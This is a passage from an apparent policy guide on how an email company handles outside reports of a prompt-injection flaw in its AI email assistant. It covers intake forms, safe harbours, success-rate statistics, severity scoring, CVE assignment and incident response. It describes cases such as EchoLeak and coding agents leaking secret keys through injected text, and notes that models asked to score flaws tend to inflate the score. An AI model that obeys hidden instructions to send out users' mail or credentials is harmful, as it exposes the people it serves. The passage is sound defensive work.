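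Finders most easily leave out the number of attempts, because people naturally report the one that worked. The count needs to include failures. Ten attempts in one long conversation also differ from ten in separate conversations, because earlier messages influence later answers. Where a programme sets a minimum success rate, as OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty does, whether a report qualifies also depends on the count.

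Only two of the 12 systems, CERT/CC's and Google's, include a question about publication in their forms, although recipients of reports told the FLARE-AI team that this information was critical for deciding what to handle first. A company has very little time to respond if the crafted message is already on social media.

A finder who has tried the same text on other products should say so. *Policy Pulse* describes a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that AISI's testers developed in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query they tried. A technique like that may affect every product built on the model, and the email company might be the first to hear of it.

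Only the description, the full input and what happened should be compulsory, because they are enough to start work. Reporters should be able to answer "unknown" to the other questions. Academics in the consultation objected to questions about the cause of a flaw, because an outsider cannot tell whether the training data or a hidden instruction is responsible. The company's staff will have to identify the cause.

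### The FLARE-AI form

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built an open-source form to address the five problems. It starts with three yes/no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers sort reports into real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards. The researcher's crafted message would count as a vulnerability, or as a security incident if a customer had already lost mail because of it.

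Any company can easily add a question about harm to its intake form, and doing so supplies part of the link between disclosure policy and incident plan that the UK code leaves out. The question needs careful wording, because coordination bodies in the consultation found "real-world" ambiguous, and the team changed the question to ask whether harm had already occurred.

After these questions, the finder sees only the fields that apply to that type of report. Six are compulsory, and the finder can fill in up to 30. The form then produces a machine-readable file, which the recipient's software can sort and store. The finder can download the file and send it privately, or choose from dozens of developers, agencies and databases and have the form deliver it to several at once. If the finder names a particular model, the form suggests its developer as a recipient. By default, the form does not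 store the report.

The paper is less clear about anonymity. It makes contact details optional, after experts objected that requiring them would deter people, but elsewhere it lists a "reporter identifier" among the required fields. Staff cannot ask an anonymous finder questions or agree on a publication date with them. The email company could avoid most of this problem by accepting throwaway email addresses and letting anyone with a reference number read and answer messages on the report page.

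Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports, speeds up triage or improves coordination. Sessions with security researchers revealed confusing terms and missing options, which the team fixed, but could not show whether more people would report flaws. The team leaves that question to future work, along with support for flaws that pass from one company's AI system to another's through an API. The email assistant is such a case, so its maker would still have to work out whether the supplier needs a copy of the report.

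Sending one report to many recipients also means more people learn about a flaw before it is fixed. The team acknowledges that attackers could get hold of such reports. Companies that share them need an embargo. The team also expects smaller developers to find machine-readable reports harder to adopt. The email company can start without them and just borrow the questions.

### Why researchers fear account bans as well as lawsuits

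A good report can be used against the person who sends it, because it describes, step by step, how to do something that the product's terms of service probably forbid. In the United States, the company might sue the finder under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, or under copyright law. It could also close the finder's account, which is quicker and doesn't involve a court. Testing a hosted AI model requires an account, so a ban can end months of work.

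*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Midjourney and Inflection have suspended researchers during public interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist without warning or explanation while the artist was investigating whether its pictures copied existing work. The fees lost through such suspensions can soon reach hundreds of dollars. There is little evidence on how common the suspensions are. Most of it comes from informal conversations among researchers who had gone ahead with their tests, so it would leave out people who were too worried to start.

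The 2024 paper proposes that companies make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue. The company declares good-faith testing authorised under anti-hacking law, makes no copyright claim for bypassing technical protections, and waives any terms of service that would forbid the research. The second, a technical safe harbour, protects researchers' accounts. The company makes reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers, gives them a transparent appeal if it suspends them, and restores their accounts if the suspension was wrong.

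In return for protection, researchers test only what is in scope, report promptly and leave other people's data alone. If they come across such data by accident, they stop, report it and delete their copies. They also keep details of the vulnerability confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days.

Some companies already had safe harbours in 2024, but these mostly covered traditional security research. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "sole discretion" to decide whether someone had acted in good faith, which makes the promise much weaker because the company could withdraw protection after an embarrassing report. OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal.

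Attackers may call themselves researchers to claim these protections. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection depends on what people did, which a court can examine afterwards, and that someone who stole data or never reported the flaw would not qualify. This works well for lawsuits but less well for account bans, because a company may have to stop a suspicious user within minutes, before it can know whether a report will follow.

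The 2024 paper proposes two ways to avoid this. Universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse of their access, or companies could offer an independent appeal after a suspension. Advance approval prevents interruptions but doesn't help someone who finds a flaw by accident. The email company has a simpler option, which is to let anyone open a marked test account with a mailbox of invented messages that can send mail only to other test accounts. The company need not suspend these accounts automatically, because a successful attack would leak no real data.

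No company can guarantee that researchers won't be prosecuted. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that its prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but *Policy Pulse* points out that this policy does not bind courts, private litigants or the states. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of the bounty platform HackerOne, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. Testing a model for bias, for instance, may not count as security research. In May 2026 Britain still had no statutory defence for security researchers, so they have even more reason there to want the system owner's written permission.

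### HackerOne's safe harbour and its limits

HackerOne (2026) introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026 as a standard text that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it treats good-faith AI research as authorised, takes no legal action over it and grants limited exemptions from its terms of service. The company also supports researchers if a third party pursues them over authorised work. The text covers tests that older safe harbours may miss, such as attempts to bypass a model's safeguards or provoke unintended output.

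HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the guide for its customers, also bars a company from deciding alone whether research was in good faith. If the company and the researcher disagree, they should look to established practice. The company cannot withdraw the protection later or make it depend on terms that the researcher accepts only when submitting the report. The email company could include these rules in its own policy without joining the platform.

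HackerOne applies its older safe harbour for security research to new programmes by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Adopting the AI version does not change a programme's scope, so a company could display its badge and still exclude jailbreaks. Finders therefore need to read the scope as well.

The AI safe harbour covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. This is sensible, because nobody can give permission on behalf of someone else, but it leaves a large gap for products like the email assistant. The email company can authorise tests of its app, its filters and the assistant's permissions, but not an attack on the supplier's model, which every crafted message passes through.

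The supplier will usually see such a test as traffic from the email company's account. If it mistakes the test for an attack, it may suspend the account, cutting off every customer. The email company should ask the supplier to agree, preferably in their contract, to let outsiders test the assistant and to make no legal claim against those who follow the published rules. If the supplier refuses, the policy has to warn researchers that the safe harbour does not cover the supplier's model.

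HackerOne suggests that a clear authorisation may also help the company show that a researcher's test was not a reportable data breach, because some privacy laws distinguish authorised from unauthorised access. It offers this only as a possibility, and it has an interest in making safe harbours attractive because it sells testing services. If a researcher has seen a real customer's mail, the company should still ask its lawyers.

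### The US copyright exemption

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions every three years, and one already covers good-faith security research. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that in October 2024 the Office refused to add another for "trustworthiness" research on AI systems, such as tests for bias.

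The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that the Office refused the exemption partly because three common techniques do not in themselves violate Section 1201: using prompt injection or jailbreak prompts to get past a model's safeguards, opening a new account after a ban, and getting round limits on the number of requests. Researchers may still be at risk if they break encryption to study bias or if their testing falls under another anti-hacking law. The Center's account comes from a participant in the debate, since it describes the role of the Hacking Policy Council, which had asked for the clarification.

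In October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office announced that it would recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. The exemption for good-faith security research is listed in the Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*, so it should continue until October 2030. The first comments on ten classes of new, expanded or disputed exemptions are due on 7 December 2026. Researchers had planned to ask again for an exemption covering AI trustworthiness, but the current exemptions stay in place until October 2027.

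Even if the exemption is granted, it will not stop a company from closing an account or suing for breach of its terms. A company's own safe harbour can address both immediately.

### Material that is illegal to possess

Finders are normally advised to send evidence. If the evidence is child sexual abuse material, real or AI-generated, following that advice could be a crime, because in many places it is illegal to possess or send such material whatever the reason. Staff who open the report may also be at risk. A safe harbour does not remove these risks, because it covers only the company's own claims and prosecution is up to the state.

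Only one of the 12 systems in the FLARE-AI survey, the AI Incident Database, gave guidance on illegal material in its form. Google has a separate route for reporting illegal content. FLARE-AI stops anyone who answers yes to its question about this material and directs them to the proper authorities. That keeps illegal files out of the system, but the developer also needs to learn that its model can produce them.

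Child safety organisations recommended sending two reports. In the first, the reporter sends the detailed evidence to a body that can handle it, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, and follows that body's instructions. The second warns about the flaw without including images, prompts or detailed descriptions. Some experts would also remove free-text boxes from the second report, because even a description might amount to distributing illegal content.

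The email company's policy should forbid attempts to produce such material, even as a test. It should tell anyone who comes across some by accident to stop, not to copy or forward it, and to contact the relevant authority. A report to the company needs to give only the product, the time, a session reference and the type of problem. The intake form should show the warning before anyone can attach a file. A lawyer should check this part of the policy for each country where the company operates.

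### What payment adds and costs

A bounty can persuade skilled people to spend weeks on one product, and it gives them a reason to report to the company first. This matters most for difficult work, such as finding universal jailbreaks. But payment also attracts people who submit many weak reports in the hope that one will earn something, and AI has made such reports very easy to write.

According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company's main bounty now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and the average report is three times as long, because people use AI agents both to find vulnerabilities and to write about them. A duplicate can be correct, unlike most of the reports that flooded Google's open-source bounty. It still takes time to read, and the finder may have done honest work for nothing.

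Google's figures do not show how much of the increase is due to payment, since AI has made flaws easier for everyone to find. Unpaid finders also have reasons to send many reports, such as public credit. Still, a company that offers money will probably get more reports.

Prompt injection makes duplicate reports harder to recognise. Security researchers told the FLARE-AI team that slightly different prompts could flood a system with reports of a single flaw, and suggested software that compares the meaning of reports rather than their exact wording. This helps with sorting, but it may miss duplicates when very different messages succeed for the same reason. If a hundred messages all work because the assistant can send mail without asking, the email company should treat them as one flaw and pay only for the first report, if it pays at all. It has to explain this rule in advance, because otherwise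 the people who send the later reports will reasonably feel cheated.

Strict evidence rules reduce the number of worthless reports. An AI system can easily write a convincing account of an attack that never happened, but inventing a session link that matches the company's logs is harder. The email company could close any bounty claim that lacks the original message and a matching test session. It should not reject a report just because AI wrote it. Google expects AI agents to keep taking part and wants to help them improve.

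Google will publish more reports. Those submitted from 1 December 2026 that earn $10,000 or more will appear on its website automatically, at least 30 days after the fix and 7 days after the reward. Finders can remain anonymous and suggest edits before publication. Google wants researchers and their agents to learn from good examples. Publication might also keep finders from pursuing flaws that Google has already fixed, but it can't prevent duplicates that arrive before the fix.

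Payment can come with unwelcome conditions too, such as the non-disclosure agreement attached to Anthropic's biggest jailbreak reward. A finder who wants to warn other companies may prefer to give up the reward rather than sign.

The email company should start without a bounty and say so in its policy. It can answer reports promptly and thank reporters publicly at little expense, and in the first few months it will learn how many reports its staff can handle. Once it has fixed the flaws its own testers can find, it could invite a few of its best reporters to a paid programme aimed at the outcomes it fears most, such as leaked mailboxes. It should keep the public reporting route open to everyone else.

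## Confirming a report, rating it and giving it an identifier

The email company now has the researcher's report, with the original message attached and a count of 7 successes in 10 attempts. Staff have to confirm that the attack works before they can decide how urgent it is. One or two tries are not enough, because a language model usually picks each word partly at random from a list of likely ones, so the same message can succeed once and then fail. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security, argues that anyone assessing an AI agent therefore has to consider how likely an attack is to succeed, not only whether it can.

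### How many attempts are enough

Suppose staff send the crafted message to a test mailbox 20 times, each time in a new conversation, and the attack succeeds 12 times. The observed rate is 60%, but the true rate, meaning the rate over a very large number of attempts, could be quite different. An attack with a true rate of 50% would succeed at least 12 times in about a quarter of such tests.

A confidence interval gives a range of plausible true rates. The Wilson interval suits this job because it stays fairly reliable when there are few attempts. If p is the observed share of successes, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 (the value for a 95% interval), the two limits are:

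(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 1 of 20 | 5% | 1% to 24% |
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |

Some programmes set a minimum success rate, such as the 50% in OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty. Twelve successes in 20 attempts are not enough to show that an attack meets this minimum, since the true rate could easily be 40%. With 20 attempts, the finder would need 15 successes before the whole confidence interval lay above 50%. With 100 attempts, 60 successes are just enough.

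A company that sets a minimum should therefore say whether it means the true rate or the observed share in a fixed number of attempts. The observed share is easier to apply and less of a burden on finders, who may have to pay for each attempt or risk a suspended account. The company should also set the number of attempts in advance. Otherwise a finder can run five batches of 20 and report the best one, and staff who want to close the case can stop after a run of failures.

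The supplier of a hosted model may also change it between the report and the test. Suppose the email company's staff try the message a week later and it works once in 20 attempts. The interval for that result does not overlap with the one for the researcher's 7 in 10, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference. The supplier may have updated the model, a colleague may have changed the assistant's instructions, or the researcher's account may have had different settings. Staff should check the logs for the version the researcher used and, if the supplier still offers it, repeat the test on it.

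If the old version is gone, the logs from the researcher's session are the best evidence. The company should not reject the report as impossible to reproduce when its own logs record 40 test messages going to a second address. An accidental improvement may also disappear with the next update.

### Rare but severe flaws

An attack that works once in 100 attempts can still matter, because email costs almost nothing to send. If an attacker sent the message to 10,000 customers whose assistants read it, about 100 mailboxes would leak. Sending it 100 times to a single customer would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Staff testing the same message would need 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work once, so a short test with no successes is weak evidence that the attack doesn't work.

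A fair policy sets no minimum success rate for severe outcomes. The email company could accept any report of leaked mail if it can confirm a single success in its logs, and use the success rate to help decide how quickly to act and the size of any payment. When staff cannot reproduce a severe flaw, they should tell the finder how many attempts they made and on which version, and keep the case open. It is also fairer for the company to run the long test, since it can automate hundreds of attempts on its own accounts.

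### What a CVSS score measures

Once staff have confirmed the flaw, they rate its severity. A CVSS base score combines how easily someone can exploit the vulnerability with how much a successful attack damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. Ease of exploitation depends on whether the attack works over the internet, needs special conditions, requires an account or requires the victim to do something. The score describes the vulnerability in general, not the risk to a particular customer.

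EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the real case closest to the email company's. Copilot is an assistant that draws on a business's own mail and documents. Researchers at the security group Aim Labs found that an attacker could use a simple email to steal data from it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that the attack did not rely on any specific behaviour by the user. Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished the patch in May, and the findings came out on 11 June.

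The public record, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), has two scores for the same flaw. Microsoft gave it 9.3 (critical), and the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST, gave it 7.5 (high). Both used CVSS version 3.1 and agreed that the attack was easy, giving it 3.9 points for exploitability. Microsoft gave 4.7 points for impact because it counted a small loss of integrity and judged that a flaw in one component had harmed another. CVSS multiplies the total by 1.08 when another component is harmed, so Microsoft's score was (3.9 + 4.7) × 1.08, or 9.3. NVD counted no loss of integrity and no harm to another component, so its score was 3.9 + 3.6, or 7.5.

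Neither answer is plainly wrong, because an assistant reads mail, files and calendars, and it is hard to say where the assistant ends and those systems begin. CVSS 4.0 handles this better by rating damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to other systems. OWASP considers the ratings for other systems particularly important for agents, which can pass an attack on to every tool they can reach.

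CVSS fits AI badly in other ways. It has no field for an attack's success rate, so assessors can only approximate unreliability by rating the attack as more difficult. It also measures only damage to systems and data, so a jailbreak that yields instructions for a weapon scores zero. The bounty platform Intigriti argues that CVSS is still the right tool for many AI security findings but that AI safety needs something specific to each customer. This seems right, and it suits a company with separate routes for security and safety reports.

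Finders increasingly send a score with their report, often one that an AI model has produced. Erick Galinkin of the chipmaker Nvidia warned at a July 2026 forum on AI and vulnerability discovery that models asked for a score tend to inflate it (CVE Program, 2026). Models may do better when they judge each CVSS attribute separately against its definition. The email company's staff could use a model this way to prepare a rating, but they should check every attribute themselves.

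### Scales made for AI

Microsoft announced a severity scale for AI in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). The scale classifies attacks mainly by their result. A prompt injection that lets an attacker steal another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, is rated critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything and important if the victim has to click. If the attacker can only influence the text of an answer, Microsoft treats it as a content issue and assesses it under its separate responsible AI principles.

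For other attacks, the rating depends on what the model is for and how sensitive its data is. Poisoning a model is critical if the model makes decisions about other users, but low if only the attacker sees the results. Copying a confidential model is critical, while copying a public one is low. Microsoft treats extraction of a model's hidden starting instructions as out of scope, even though they sometimes contain passwords.

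The main advantage of this scale is speed, since staff can find the right row in a few minutes. A finder can also see in advance how Microsoft will probably rate the report. But the scale has only four levels and doesn't explicitly include an attack's success rate, though Microsoft also considers how easy the attack is to carry out.

Google rates an attack's impact and probability separately in its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI products before the company opened a dedicated AI programme. Impact includes breaches of privacy, financial loss, other harm to users and the number of people at risk. Probability depends on what the attacker needs beforehand, such as access to the victim's device, and on how likely the victim is to notice. The two ratings together determine the reward, which ranges from a public credit to $13,337. A severe but improbable attack and a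 probable one with little impact both earn $1,337.

This is a good model for rare AI flaws because a low probability reduces the reward without excluding the report. Google's list does not mention attacks that fail at random, but their success rate would fit under probability. The dedicated programme also considers novelty, according to *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* (McDade, 2025). Novelty is a sensible basis for a reward, but it should not affect how quickly a company acts, because a known attack can be as harmful as a new one.

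OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), now at version 0.8, starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adds points for features that make an agent more dangerous. Assessors give each of ten features 0, 0.5 or 1:

- acting without human approval
- the power of its tools
- control through natural language
- use of context from its surroundings
- varying behaviour for identical input
- decisions that are hard to trace
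- memory between sessions
- changes of identity or permissions
- work with other agents
- the ability to change itself

They then calculate:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of features / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if criminals already use the attack, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 when there are no effective protections, 0.83 when there are partial ones and 0.67 when strong ones have passed realistic tests.

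OWASP has not yet shown that these numbers match real damage, and it describes the 0.67 as provisional. It rates seven of its ten example risks as critical and three as high, including one that CVSS rated at 2.1. High scores are expected because the examples illustrate serious risks and assume no mitigation, but a scale that puts nearly everything near the top will not help a small team decide what to do first.

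OWASP's advice on using the score is more useful than the exact number. When the uplift is large compared with the CVSS score, OWASP recommends limiting what the agent can do rather than focusing on the underlying flaw. It also warns against averaging scores or using decimal differences to rank flaws within the same severity band.

CISA's Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a short series of questions instead of a single number. For EchoLeak, CISA recorded no known exploitation, an attack that could be automated and total technical impact. Answers like these are more useful to the email company in deciding what to do today than the difference between 7.5 and 9.3. OWASP is working on a version of SSVC for agents.

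### Rating the email assistant's flaw

The hidden instructions took effect after the researcher asked the assistant to summarise new mail. On Microsoft's scale, the flaw's rating depends on whether that request counts as user interaction. Under a strict reading it does, so the rating is Important. If the assistant summarises new mail automatically, the rating is Critical.

To calculate an AIVSS score, staff first need a CVSS 4.0 score. The attack works over the internet, is not complex, needs no account and exposes the whole mailbox. For simplicity, staff can treat the assistant and mailbox as one system and count only the loss of confidentiality. The CVSS score is then 7.1 if the customer has to ask for a summary and 8.7 if not.

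The assistant scores 1 each for acting without approval, control through natural language and varying behaviour, 0.5 each for its tools, context, traceability and memory, and 0 for the other three features, for a total of 5. For a customer who asks for a summary, the uplift is 2.9 × 0.5 × 0.97, or about 1.4, which brings the score to 8.5.

| How the assistant comes to read the message | Microsoft | CVSS 4.0 | AIVSS |
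|---|---|---|---|
| The customer asks for a summary | Important | 7.1 (high) | 8.5 (high) |
| The assistant summarises new mail automatically | Critical | 8.7 (high) | 9.3 (critical) |

The email company should use the second row for both. People ask an email assistant for summaries all day, so an attacker only has to wait. Microsoft recorded EchoLeak as needing no user interaction.

If the company made the assistant ask the customer before sending anything, and realistic tests showed that nobody could bypass this step, the AIVSS score in the first row would fall to 5.5. Part of that drop comes from counting the same change twice, once as less autonomy and once as a mitigation. The score should still fall, because the hidden instructions could no longer make the assistant send out the mailbox without the customer's agreement.

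None of these scales helps with reports that arrive through the safety route. For a jailbreak, staff could instead judge how serious the worst likely harm is, how much the model's answer adds to what is freely available, and how many different requests the technique works on.

### When an AI flaw gets a CVE identifier

A CVE identifier names a vulnerability but does not rate its severity. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the identifiers. Many CNAs are software suppliers, and others include bounty platforms and national response teams. There were more than 530 CNAs by August 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026).

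Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025), a CNA should assign an identifier if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the vulnerability is or will become public, and the product is within its remit. It should also make the vulnerability public if significant harm is possible, or if anyone other than the supplier has to act or assess the risk. A fix does not have to exist. "Should" marks a recommendation here, as in the UK code.

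The CNA responsible for the product, often its supplier, has the first chance to assign an identifier. If the vulnerability is already public and that CNA refuses or fails to answer within 72 hours, a higher body in the programme has to decide whether the vulnerability exists. If it does, that body must direct another CNA to assign the identifier, so a supplier cannot prevent one simply by staying silent. If the vulnerability is not yet public, someone who disagrees with a refusal has to use the programme's dispute process.

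CNAs may not refuse an identifier solely because a product runs in the cloud or uses AI. A tag on the record marks products that exist only as hosted services. Model behaviour must have a security impact to qualify, such as giving an attacker more access, so an invented meeting or a biased ranking normally would not. A jailbreak usually would not qualify either, because the rules exclude most ways of evading detection unless the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to detect it.

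The definition of a vulnerability also includes behaviour that violates "an explicit or implicit security policy". A published statement of what a product is meant to do makes this part of the definition easier to apply. If a CNA is still unsure after a reasonable effort to decide, it should assign an identifier so that people can at least discuss the problem under one name.

Several of the rules bear directly on the crafted message:

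- Different wordings of the message do not each need an identifier, because CNAs should count vulnerabilities by whether someone can fix them independently.
- If a filter blocks some wordings but not others, the CNA may treat what remains as a new vulnerability or keep the old identifier.
- An insecure default setting should count as a vulnerability, but a well-documented option that a customer chooses to switch on should not. It therefore matters whether the assistant sends mail without asking from the first day. Even if the customer chose this setting, the company can hardly argue that the customer agreed to obey strangers' emails.
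- When one product is vulnerable because it uses another, each gets its own identifier if there is a secure way to use the underlying product. If there is no secure way, they share one. Experts disagree about whether anyone can safely let a language model act on untrusted text, but the rules recommend separate identifiers when a CNA is unsure.

The email company should therefore ask for an identifier for its own assistant without waiting for the supplier to decide whether the model is at fault. A small firm is unlikely to be a CNA, but it can ask one that covers its product. If no other CNA is suitable, it can ask MITRE, the non-profit that runs the programme.

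### What the CVE programme and CISA have said about AI

The CVE programme has been trying to clarify its position since at least early 2025, when its AI working group was drafting a document on the subject, according to its *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*. The group later produced a draft playbook for organisations that release AI products, covering prompt injection among other problems. According to CVE Program minutes, the group believes most issues arise in applications built on models, not in the models themselves. If so, companies like the email company will have to request many of the identifiers.

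Evidence from open-source software gives this view some support. For *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories*, Ayala and Garcia (2025) collected 6,427 reports about AI and other projects from the bounty platform huntr. The most common type of vulnerability in AI projects was path traversal, a familiar flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. However, huntr focuses on the code around models, so its reports would contain few attacks on the models themselves.

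Ayala and Garcia also found that 44.4% of the CVE identifiers assigned to these AI vulnerabilities were missing from NVD, partly because NIST had fallen behind in 2024. Companies that rely on NVD for alerts would not have received any about the missing vulnerabilities. Among AI vulnerabilities with a severity rating, 49.5% remained unfixed, compared with almost none in other projects. That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the AI reports were more recent, so developers had had less time to deal with them.

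CISA, which pays for the CVE programme, wants AI companies to play a larger part in it. In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads its vulnerability response work, said AI companies "should be better represented", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). An expert at ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, said he would welcome them as CNAs. Both were speaking mainly about the growing number of vulnerabilities that AI models find in other people's software.

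The CVE Program's proposed *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies assign identifiers to vulnerabilities they discover, for an initial six months. The companies would have to provide reproducible evidence, have a person check each finding and, if the supplier is itself a CNA, leave the decision on assigning an identifier to the supplier. Any publicly disclosed vulnerability that meets the programme's criteria should receive an identifier, however low its severity. The pilot would give AI companies more practice with the system, but it does not specify when they should publish flaws in their own models and agents.

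### Fixes without public notice

EchoLeak shows that a vulnerability in a hosted AI product can go through the ordinary CVE process. Microsoft reserved the identifier in April 2025, a month before it finished the fix, and the record carries the tag for hosted services. Information Security Buzz reports that Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on its own servers and that users did not have to do anything. The record was still worth publishing because customers could check whether anything suspicious had happened before May, and other companies with similar assistants learned what to test for. But the record gives no version number, so customers cannot tell from it exactly when their data was exposed.

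A dispute in 2026 concerned flaws that received no such record. In *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (15 April 2026), the security engineer Aonan Guan reported that text from outside contributors could make three AI agents leak secret keys and access tokens. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent all run on GitHub Actions, a service that automates tasks for software projects. Two researchers at Johns Hopkins University, Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong, assisted Guan, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

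The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that Anthropic paid a $100 bounty, GitHub paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed sum. The payments suggest that all three companies accepted the reports as valid. None of them assigned a CVE identifier or published an advisory, although Anthropic had rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 on CVSS, according to Guan's timeline as reported in *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*.

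Guan objected that some projects had fixed their settings to a vulnerable version. Without an advisory, he told The Register, "those users may never know they are vulnerable – or under attack".

Guan has the better case for software that users install and update themselves. Someone other than the supplier then has to act, which is one of the two situations in which the CVE rules recommend publication. Users need to know that a safer version exists, even if, as a vendor could argue, prompt injection is a general weakness of language models and no single version is to blame. The vendor can describe the fix as partial. The case is less clear when the vendor can protect all users by making a change on its own servers, though Microsoft, which owns GitHub, published a record for EchoLeak in that situation.

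In August 2026 researchers presented further flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026), all three companies released mitigations, and Anthropic also assigned CVE-2026-54316 to the flaw in Claude Code. Anthropic was therefore willing to use the CVE system for a prompt injection in one of its own agents, four months after Guan's complaint.

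## When a report becomes an incident, and an incident becomes a disclosure

The email company has confirmed that the crafted message works and has rated the flaw as severe, but it still doesn't know whether anyone has exploited the flaw against a customer. If someone has, the company must also follow its incident plan to stop the harm, find the victims and help them. An incident can also lead to a report, as when staff tracing a leak find a flaw that other firms share and need to know about.

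### The stages of incident response

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the third revision of NIST's SP 800-61, divides incident response into three stages.

- Detect. Staff look for signs of an attack, analyse them, and declare an incident if they meet criteria that the company set in advance.
- Respond. They work out what happened, stop it from spreading, remove the cause and inform the people who need to know.
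- Recover. They return the system to normal operation.

Preparation comes before all three and includes deciding who may shut down a system. When the previous edition appeared in 2012, incidents were fairly rare and companies usually dealt with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues advise companies to share lessons as they learn them.

NIST's guidance puts vulnerability reports from outsiders under preparation, with medium priority for incident response, and their reports of possible incidents under the response stage, with high priority. The researcher's message could be either kind, and the company can't tell which until it has searched its logs. Someone therefore has to move the report from one process to the other, and the guidance sets no time limit for doing so.

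The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open, applies NIST's stages of incident response to AI in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). It asks companies to record the input, the output, the model version, any documents the model retrieved and every use of a tool. These records matter more for AI than for ordinary software. Microsoft points out that responders traditionally find a defect by replaying the incident, which is unreliable with an AI model, so the original output may be the only proof of what the model did.

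CoSAI also warns that attackers can target the AI tools that investigators use, and suggests running those tools in an isolated environment. In the email case, an investigator who asks an AI assistant to summarise the malicious messages may set off the hidden instructions again, so the company should not investigate with any assistant that can send mail.

CoSAI's sample procedure for prompt injection is less useful. Software first scans prompts, retrieved documents and the agent's settings for known attack patterns. If it finds one, staff suspend the user's session, filter the document or take the agent offline, depending on where the text came from. They then alert the security team and record the event. A newly written message may match no known pattern, and the procedure would then end after the scan. It also has no step for finding earlier victims, which is the email company's most urgent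 task.

A small company does not need a separate incident plan for AI. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, presents its framework as an extension of existing incident response, and CoSAI likewise builds on NIST's stages. The email company can add a few pages to its ordinary plan, covering what to log, which features to switch off and how to reach the supplier.

### What turns a report into an incident

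The email company should treat a report as an incident if it finds any of the following:

- Evidence of exploitation. The logs show mail going to a stranger, a customer's contacts receive messages that the customer never wrote, or the finder has seen other people using the attack.
- Harm under way. The assistant is sending out private mail now, whether or not anyone understands why.
- Leaked details. The crafted message is on social media, or somebody has broken the embargo.

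In the last case, customers may not have lost anything yet, so it falls outside the usual meaning of an incident, which is harm that has already occurred. NIST's wider definition includes anything that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" information or a system. This definition is better for deciding when to act, because anyone can copy a working message once it is public. But "imminently" cannot cover every serious vulnerability, or the incident team would have no time for real attacks. A sensible test is whether anyone besides the company, the finder and others bound by the embargo is likely to have the attack.

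The company often has to decide before it has proof. Nelson and colleagues recommend applying the criteria to what staff know and assume about the activity, taking known false alarms into account. The email company should therefore declare an incident when one of these conditions probably holds, because a missed attack could compromise customers' private mail, while a false alarm takes up an evening for a few people.

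### The handover, step by step

The time limits below are a suggestion for a small company with someone on call day and night. Only reports of possible leaks or attacks need to wake that person. The intake form's question about harm can trigger the alert.

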